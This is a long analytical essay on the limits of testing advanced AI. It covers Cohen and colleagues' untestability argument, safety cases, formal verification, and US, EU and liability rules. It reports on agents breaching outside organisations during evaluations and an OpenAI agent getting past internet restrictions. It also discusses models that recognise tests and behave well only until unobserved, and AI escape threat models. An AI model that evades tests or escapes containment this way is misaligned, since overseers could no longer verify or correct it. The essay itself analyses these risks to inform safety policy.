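Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, argue that some future systems will be impossible to test for the most important danger. They are concerned with *long-term planning agents*, which choose plans according to how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. The argument has four steps:

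1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could escape human control if it got the chance.
2. It would have an incentive to do so, because people who can switch it off threaten its goal.
3. Giving it a real chance, to see what it does, is dangerous.
4. Giving it a fake chance works only until it recognises the trick. After that, it will behave well in order to pass.

Testing such an agent would therefore be either dangerous or uninformative, and Cohen and colleagues want governments to prohibit developers from building one. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen warned that researchers could spend years showing that tricks work on existing agents, and that none of those results would apply to the first agent that recognizes the tricks.

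#### Whether agents would want to escape

The incentive is the most speculative step. Cohen argues that an agent trained to maximise a reward would do best by seizing control of the reward and removing anyone who might interfere. He concedes that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but thinks nobody knows how to make them. He has also proposed a design that should lack the incentive. The agent works in a sealed room and maximises only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so changing the world outside does not increase its reward.

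Cohen described existing chatbots as weak members of the worrying class, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. The cheating that METR recorded is evidence that models now seek high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, but not that they seek lasting control over people, which would require goals extending well beyond a single task.

#### Whether tests are dangerous

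Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

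On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

The testers did not mean to give these agents a real chance to do harm, but they wrongly thought they had closed off the outside world. The danger therefore applies to a wider range of tests than Cohen and colleagues had in mind. The harm was recoverable, though, and both companies learned a great deal from it. A dangerous test can still be informative if somebody can repair the damage. If an agent could permanently escape control, a test might reveal the problem too late for anyone to act on it.

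#### Whether tests would be uninformative

A staged opportunity to misbehave is useless only if the agent both recognises it and behaves better as a result. Existing models recognise tests imperfectly, so staged opportunities can still catch misbehaviour. Suppose an agent mistakes one staged opportunity in 20 for a real one, and tries to escape whenever it makes that mistake. Over 100 independent tests, testers would have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once.

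A more patient agent would defeat this method. It could behave well until it saw evidence that no tester could plausibly fake, so testers could run any number of simulations without learning anything about what it would do after that. A developer would have no obvious way to know when the agent had stopped suspecting a test.

The dilemma is therefore a strong reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone once a model can plan patiently and cause irreversible harm, though it doesn't prove that tests of present models are worthless. Developers may not know when a model has reached that point. In *Certified Uncertain*, Depp also argues that no finite test can certify an AI system as safe, but he draws the opposite conclusion about policy. He opposes licensing and wants developers to keep testing and correcting their systems instead. His approach makes sense for failures that people can survive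 and fix, but it doesn't address Cohen and colleagues' concern about a failure after which nobody can correct anything.

### What better testing could fix

Defenders of testing can reply that most of these failures come from poor tests, and that better ones are possible.

Better elicitation, meaning more skilful attempts to get the most out of a model, helps testers find capabilities they would otherwise miss. It should be most useful for assessing the risk of misuse by amateurs, since a well-funded team can try everything an amateur would. It is less reassuring about governments with similar resources, and it doesn't show what a model would do with its abilities.

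Examining a model's internals is the most direct answer to evaluation awareness, because it doesn't depend on the model saying that it is being tested. Testers can suppress the awareness, as Anthropic did, and see how the model's behavior changes. But the methods are immature. Heidari and colleagues had to pick the best layer in each model, and in some layers their measure did worse than chance. Researchers may also find nothing suspicious only because they looked for the wrong pattern. Outsiders can't do this work on most frontier models, because the companies keep the weights private.

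More realistic tests also make models' awareness of being tested less of a problem. One approach is to take a real conversation, remove the last part and let the new model continue it. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages. OpenAI has also found that models can notice when a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers. Connecting the model to real tools would avoid this, but then its mistakes have real effects, as they did in July 2026.

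Giving outside evaluators access addresses a different weakness, that developers test their own models. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning and information about internal incidents. METR considers such access essential because an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether training has made it safer or just better at evading monitoring. But OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

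## Safety cases and technical guarantees

Even after thorough internal and external testing, a developer still has to explain why imperfect results mean that a model is safe enough to release. Other dangerous industries require that explanation in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Anyone reading the case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

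Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules gave companies little reason to think about how their own plants might fail. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case has to show how much risk is left, so a company can't meet the requirement just by reporting that it ran the best available tests.

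### Building a case for one model

A company that wants to release a chatbot might claim that the chatbot can't give serious help with a biological weapon, even to someone who gets past its refusals. Buhl and colleagues call this an *inability argument*. It relies on what the model can't do, without counting any safeguards.

The company first has to define "serious help", and developers' own wording is vague. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that significantly help people with some technical training make a known weapon. The paper also quotes an acknowledgement that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provide significant help with novel weapons, if one takes Anthropic's wording at face value. In this example, help is serious if it at least doubles a science graduate's chance of making the weapon.

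The company will run the model on its own servers for a year, without connecting it to specialised biological software. It will tolerate a chance below 1 in 10 million per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a limit taken from an illustration by Buhl and colleagues. The top claim is that the model, in this setting, stays below that limit for biological attacks.

The company then splits the top claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A good case also lists *defeaters*, the engineering term for doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument.

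| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified every stage at which a novice would need serious help | Interviews with biologists and weapons experts | The experts missed a stage, or a way around one |
| The model gives no serious help with planning and other computer work | Novices try the tasks with and without it | They do much better with it |
| It gives no serious help in the laboratory | A randomised trial | The trial was too small to detect a doubling |
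| The tests brought out everything the model can do | Extra training, better tools, checks for deliberate underperformance | Someone finds a better method, or the model held back |
| All this stays true for a year | A forecast of improvements, plus a margin | Tools improve faster than expected |
| If everything above is true, the risk is within the limit | An estimate of how many people try and how often they succeed | Nobody knows either number |

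There is already evidence against the claim about computer work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models substantially improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks, often to expert level or beyond, and that safeguards did little to stop them. The company could reply that computer work was never the main obstacle, but the safety case would then depend much more on the laboratory claim. The 2025 trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI in laboratory work, but its margin of error included a 2.6-fold improvement, so it couldn't rule out a doubling.

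Promising a year of safety is also optimistic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that a threshold assessment may be obsolete within months, and lists abilities that its tests didn't cover, such as automating biological research and working with specialised software. Buhl and colleagues address this in their sketch by adding a buffer for a year of expected improvements in tools and prompting, and for some further training. They require a new safety case once the model has used up that buffer.

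The last sub-claim is the weakest, and no test of the model provides evidence about it. Suppose, for illustration, that science graduates without AI have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out such an attack. A model that raises their chances by half falls short of the doubling that the company defines as serious help, yet it adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year, which is 500 times the company's limit of 1 in 10 million. The company chose a doubling because a trial could plausibly measure it and chose 1 in 10 million because it sounds strict, and nothing connects the two thresholds. This is a common gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for an example company, RobotCorp, and lists as an unresolved objection (an "open defeater") that nobody derived its target of 1 in 10,000.

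Small doubts also accumulate. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%. To meet the limit, the risk when the argument fails would have to be below about 4 in 10 million, even if the risk were zero when the argument holds.

A fair reviewer would reject this case, though the rejection wouldn't show that the model is dangerous. The company would have to make a weaker claim or find a different argument.

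### Arguments for more capable models

Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer of a model with dangerous abilities can instead argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to cause it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has worked on both arguments because it thinks inability arguments are adequate only while models lack the relevant abilities. With Redwood Research, a non-profit, it sketched a case that a model working inside a company couldn't leak sensitive data. The main evidence comes from a contest in which one team tries to make the model leak the data and another tries to stop it. Another sketch uses evidence from training AI systems to debate each other.

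These are sketches, and nobody has used them to approve a real model. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, still lists open questions about how to write such cases. Safeguards can strengthen a case, though. The RobotCorp example adopted an inability argument from Google DeepMind and added human oversight and other controls. These additions made several doubts less serious that would have been fatal to the inability argument alone. But two of the remaining inability claims used the same test method, so a single flaw in it could undermine both.

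### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the lawyer who led the official review, attributes the fire to fuel that leaked and touched an exposed hot pipe.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The Haddon-Cave review concluded that a careful job would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* show that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years,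 and that they came to treat the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left around 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that there had also been relevant incidents and warning signs.

The authors were supposed to find out whether the aircraft was safe, but they looked less hard because they already believed it was. Anyone writing a safety case faces this temptation, because the task is to argue that a system is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises the same worry about AI developers. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects safety cases to help mostly by making people think more clearly. Writing them made him consider failures that are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to happen in use. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases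 work, although most practitioners believe they do.

The Nimrod safety case missed the main danger even though the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. An independent reviewer has to see the underlying evidence, have a reason to look for faults and be able to delay the decision. It also helps if someone other than the safety case's authors writes the strongest available argument that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", which would at least direct the authors' attention to the risks.

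### What outside reviewers found in AI cases

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case had not been shown to be logically sound and that important defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) remained. DeepMind had identified some of these but thought the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers answered that nobody can accept the remaining risk while such doubts are unresolved. DeepMind also didn't indicate how confident readers should be in each claim, and the reviewers recommend asking developers for this. They also recommend that reviewers decide where a case is weakest before reading the developer's opinion, which takes little effort and helps them avoid looking only at the weaknesses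 the developer points out.

Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases. In the first, which METR reviewed in October 2025, the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and agreed with its overall conclusion. But METR found several of the sub-claims weak, and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the alignment results. Anthropic's assessment had also missed minor instances of misbehaviour, which suggests it may have missed others.

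A second review, about whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research, was harsher. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

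The sabotage review also relied on evidence from after release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use that evidence, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the release wouldn't have had it. The reasoning is also uncomfortably close to the argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for years. If a failure must not happen even once, the safety case has to be good enough before the model is in use, and by METR's account the research case didn't meet that standard.

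But in these reviews METR, unlike the Nimrod's adviser, saw unpublished material, found specific errors and made its disagreements public. Such reviews aren't guaranteed to continue, because the developer usually decides whether to have one. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but did not.

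### OpenAI's guidelines

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Soon afterwards it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

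The documents should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the internal checks. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers plans to pause every affected run.

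These rules address the Nimrod's problems quite directly, if OpenAI follows them. But the dissenter still works for the company, and the leaders with a veto also have products to ship. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff. He calls the guidelines a good list but doesn't think completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is also wary of relying on lists of risks, and the worked example has this weakness because everything in it depends on the experts having thought of every stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, though OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now also requires a safety review before a model moves to internal or public use.

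In November OpenAI brought in staff from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo will check:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
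- Their reasoning would reveal it.

If a model could hide its reasoning, clean results on the other claims would mean much less, so Apollo's effort probably matters most there. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors also have no access to the company's internal messages, and that Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. An employee who knows about a serious flaw might not want to raise it if OpenAI has to be told first. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

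### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want safety arguments to rely more on mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

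Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

For an AI system that opens and closes the gates of a dam, the specification might require that the water never rises above the top of the dam. The world model would describe how rain, rivers and gate positions affect the water level, and would include a maximum rate of rainfall. The verifier would prove that the system keeps the water low enough in every storm up to that maximum. The proof would cover every combination of conditions within that limit, including bad ones that testers could miss even after a million simulated storms.

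The proof would not cover whatever the world model leaves out. In 1963 a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind Italy's Vajont dam and sent a wave over the top that killed about 2,000 people, although the dam itself survived. Ord and colleagues found this weakness in safety arguments generally. A proof can put the risk at one in a billion if the world model is right, but it does not reduce the chance that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce that chance by using many possible world models and making them deliberately pessimistic. This approach has limits, because a controller that has to allow for any conceivable landslide would keep the reservoir almost empty.

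Writing the specification may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to define formally. For the chatbot in the worked example, the specification would have to distinguish help with a vaccine from help with a weapon, and the world model would have to predict what people do with the answers. Nobody knows how to write either precisely enough for a proof to give much assurance. Requiring the system to satisfy several specifications would catch some mistakes, but not one that all the specifications share.

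Another objection is that proofs don't scale. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. It had under 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. A frontier model has many billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. Proponents reply that the verifier doesn't need to analyze the whole model. The AI could propose an action with a proof that it is safe. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small, trusted program could do the checking and block the action if the proof fails.

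AI has made the proofs easier to produce. Two months after Dalrymple and colleagues published their proposal, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems are much more capable. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has put £59 million into a programme to develop the approach. But faster proofs don't make a world model more accurate, and no world model is yet good enough to use in certifying a general-purpose assistant.

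For now, it is more realistic to prove one claim within a safety case. OpenAI says it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. A proof that the containment software never passes an agent's messages to the outside would be better evidence than any number of failed escape attempts. The proof would still depend on the hardware working as described and on staff having set up the network correctly. The Anthropic models that breached three organisations in 2026 did so during misconfigured evaluations, so a proof about the software would have helped only if it had also covered the configuration.

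## What rules for frontier AI demand beyond testing

A reviewer's decision to reject a developer's safety case has no effect unless somebody has the power to act on it. Suppose a new model passes every test its developer and outside evaluators run, but they still think there is a small, disputed chance that it could help start a pandemic or escape human control. Under most existing rules, nobody could require the developer to do anything more.

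### What existing rules can require

| Rule | Main duty | Power over a model that has passed its tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None; developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access before release | None | In effect, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | Hold the developer to its own framework | In force since January 2026 |
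| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Enacted |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, go ahead only if they are acceptable | Demand more safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
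| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None that a court would enforce | Signed, voluntary |

The executive order depends on companies' cooperation. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence and sets no penalty for companies that stay out, though they may find it harder to win government contracts.

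President Trump called the September accord with six technology companies "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody can legally enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups had objected two weeks earlier, in a letter to Senate leaders, that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies agree to (ARI, 2026).

SB 53 legally requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. *Trust but Verify* explains that the law lets companies design their own practices because they have much of the expertise, while the government checks their claims and collects evidence for future policy. But if a developer's framework tolerates a particular risk, the developer can take that risk without violating SB 53.

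The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 originally went further, prohibiting developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator could have used that clause against a model that had passed its tests, though the courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's approach.

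The European Union has the strongest powers of the six. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to define in advance which risks are acceptable, leave a margin for the limits of their tests, and go ahead only if the risk is within those bounds. If the European Commission has a serious and substantiated concern, it can demand further safeguards or take the model off the European market. But developers write their own definitions of acceptable risk. METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter and warned that it didn't believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels.

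The US government has already used export controls to stop two models, forcing Anthropic to suspend access to them for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Officials can therefore act fast, but export law doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to be suspended or what its developer must do to restore access.

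Congress may fill the gap, since Democrats won both chambers in November. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Wiblin counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks whistleblower protection and incident reporting might win enough Republican votes. Britain has a similar gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps to fill, including the need for a power to stop and for stronger safeguards for irreversible release.

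### Examiners inside the company

Brundage (2026) observes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something similar, with evaluators from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*.

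An on-site examiner can notice problems that no test of the model measures, such as a team skipping a check to meet a deadline or a badly configured network like those behind the 2026 break-ins. Such inspections make the known routes to disaster harder to overlook, but they don't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of.

Examiners may come to depend on the companies they examine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares a related plan for an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. It adds that most people who can test frontier models properly work in the private sector, and that a body with access to every unreleased model would be a prime target for spies. To address the conflict of interest, it proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing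 equipment but not for setting the standards.

Public funding doesn't guarantee that examiners will act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Fed later concluded in its own review that they had been too slow to force changes. AI examiners would need the power to halt a training run or a release, or at least a deadline by which someone else had to decide whether to do so.

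### A public hazard scale

The same unsigned proposal would have federal agencies and national laboratories sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale, based on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would publish it within six months.

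The nuclear categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far the harm would reach if nothing contained it. A plant can't qualify for a lower category by showing that an accident is unlikely. An AI scale built this way would still apply to a model that passed its tests, because passing wouldn't change what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable measure of the danger in an AI model. If the agencies relied on capability tests, a model that did badly because the testers lacked skill would be assigned too low a level of safeguards. Boeing made a similar mistake when it rated MCAS two classes too low. The agencies could reduce the problem by assigning a high level by default and letting the developer argue for a lower one, though this would put some harmless models under expensive safeguards,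 at least for a while. They could also consider facts that are easier to check, such as whether the model can use the internet and whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

### Asking a judge to stop a model

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's casualty or damage threshold. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

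After what happened to it in June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved. A court has to hear both sides and give reasons, which makes it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes.

The draft sets a very high bar for blocking a model, though. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm from not blocking it, which judges also weigh when they rule on ordinary injunctions.

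The word "imminent" is a bigger problem for catastrophic risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, or 2,000 times the draft's threshold of 50, but a judge could reasonably find that the harm wasn't imminent. The draft therefore works better for a model that is already causing harm than for one whose tail risk is untested. If the developer was about to publish the weights, the court would also have to rule within days, because an order issued after publication couldn't recall the copies.

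The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would give the government more direct authority to halt a dangerous model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. A better compromise would let an official order a short pause and require a judge to confirm or lift it within about two weeks. The judge would consider whether the danger was credible and the loss irreversible, rather than whether the danger was imminent.

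### Not building the system at all

Cohen and colleagues don't trust any test of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent, so they want governments to ban such agents and identify them by the resources and methods needed to build them. Developers would also have to report on large models that someone could turn into such an agent. Of the supplements to testing discussed here, only this one would work even if the agent could deceive every examiner and cheat on every test.

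It is hard to say where the prohibition would begin. Companies already train models to complete long tasks, and each new version plans a little further ahead. Lorica (2026) raises the same difficulty in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asking whether proposed bans on self-improving AI would apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or only to one that also runs the experiments and picks the best results.

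Legislators could set a rough limit well short of the suspected danger, as they do with speed limits. A rough limit on mirror bacteria would block little work, since hardly anyone wants to make them. A similar limit on AI agents would prohibit a lot of useful work, and the developers with the most to gain would look for designs just outside the legal definition. Production controls therefore make sense for a narrow class of agents, provided regulators revise the definition often, but they are a poor tool for governing AI in general.

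### Pauses agreed in advance

Every developer may prefer that all of them stop after a serious warning, yet none wants to stop alone. An agreement made beforehand can help because nobody knows yet who will be ahead when a warning comes. American stock exchanges adopted this kind of rule after the crash of 1987. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading on all of them for 15 minutes. The exchanges don't have to debate whether the fall is serious, and none can gain by staying open while the others close.

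OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing AI development through both collective action by developers and government measures that change their incentives. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Business Standard that such plans depend on capability thresholds that Amodei concedes are still in development.

That objection is weaker if incidents trigger the pause. No one needs to measure an agent's abilities to agree that it got onto the internet without permission, as one of OpenAI's agents did in September 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after that incident, but its competitors had no obligation to check their own systems, as they would have had under a shared trigger.

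A shared trigger also gives a company a strong reason to hide an incident, since one report would stop the whole industry. The agreement would need examiners or whistleblowers to reveal incidents, and it should specify what a developer must show before it resumes work. It would need government approval too, because antitrust law may treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel.

### Liability when the loss is larger than the company

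Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, including harm that no regulator has thought of and no test has detected. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

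The incentive weakens once the possible loss exceeds the company's assets, because nobody can collect more than the company owns. If a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a company with assets *A* expects to pay *p* × *L* when *L* is smaller than *A*, and *p* × *A* when *L* is larger, no matter how much larger.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster that costs $100 trillion, and a $10 billion safeguard would lower the chance by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard is worth $100 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company in avoided liability, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. If the disaster were human extinction, no court would be left to impose any liability. The company's executives would presumably also care about surviving, but they may think the danger is smaller than other people do.

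#### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts make companies pay for uninsurable risks in smaller cases, when the companies can still afford the damages. If an AI system caused modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company had taken. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

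If *q* is the chance of a lesser failure that reaches court, the punitive damages should be

punitive damages = *p* × *L* / *q*

Suppose a system has a one in a million chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a similar but smaller failure that does $10 million of damage. If the smaller failure happened, the punitive damages would be $100 million divided by 0.01, or $10 billion. The company's expected payments would then be about equal to the harm it expects to cause.

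This solution works well when small failures resemble large ones and happen often enough. But if the lesser failure had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the award would exceed the company's $1 trillion and the original problem would return. An AI system that behaved well until it could do irreversible harm might never cause a lesser failure.

Courts would also have to estimate *p*. After debating AI for eight weeks, the two groups of forecasters still had estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150, and awards based on them would differ by the same factor. Another obstacle is that the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual damage would rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 1,000 times. But ten years earlier it had upheld a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the potential harm was much larger than the actual harm.

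#### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer can charge more for weak safeguards, so the developer would pay for risk before anything went wrong. Lorica likes the idea but doesn't see how insurers would price risks with so little historical data. Insurers also rely on their customers not all claiming at once, but a flaw in one popular model could produce claims everywhere in the same week. The world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, together have less than about $1 trillion in capital, so they couldn't cover the $100 trillion disaster.

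Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would cover only part of the damage from a possible nuclear accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from larger claims. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as later amended, each US nuclear power site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which comes to roughly $16 billion for around 95 reactors. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

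The scheme guarantees that victims of a moderate accident get paid, and victims of a serious one don't have to prove negligence. Because every owner pays for any owner's accident, each has some reason to worry about careless competitors. But the Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at over 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The American pool would cover only a small part of such a loss, so the public would pay for most of it. The cap therefore protects companies from most of the cost of catastrophic accidents, the risk that matters most here.

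If six AI developers each pledged $50 billion, they would create a pool of $300 billion. That might pay for a very bad cyberattack, but it would cover only 0.3% of a $100 trillion loss. Legislators could copy the pool without the cap. A cap would defeat Weil's proposal by excusing developers from paying for the largest risks. The 1957 cap was meant to persuade companies to build reactors, and AI developers need little such encouragement. Even an uncapped pool pays only after the harm has happened, so it can't replace a power to stop something irreversible.

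### The case against stronger rules

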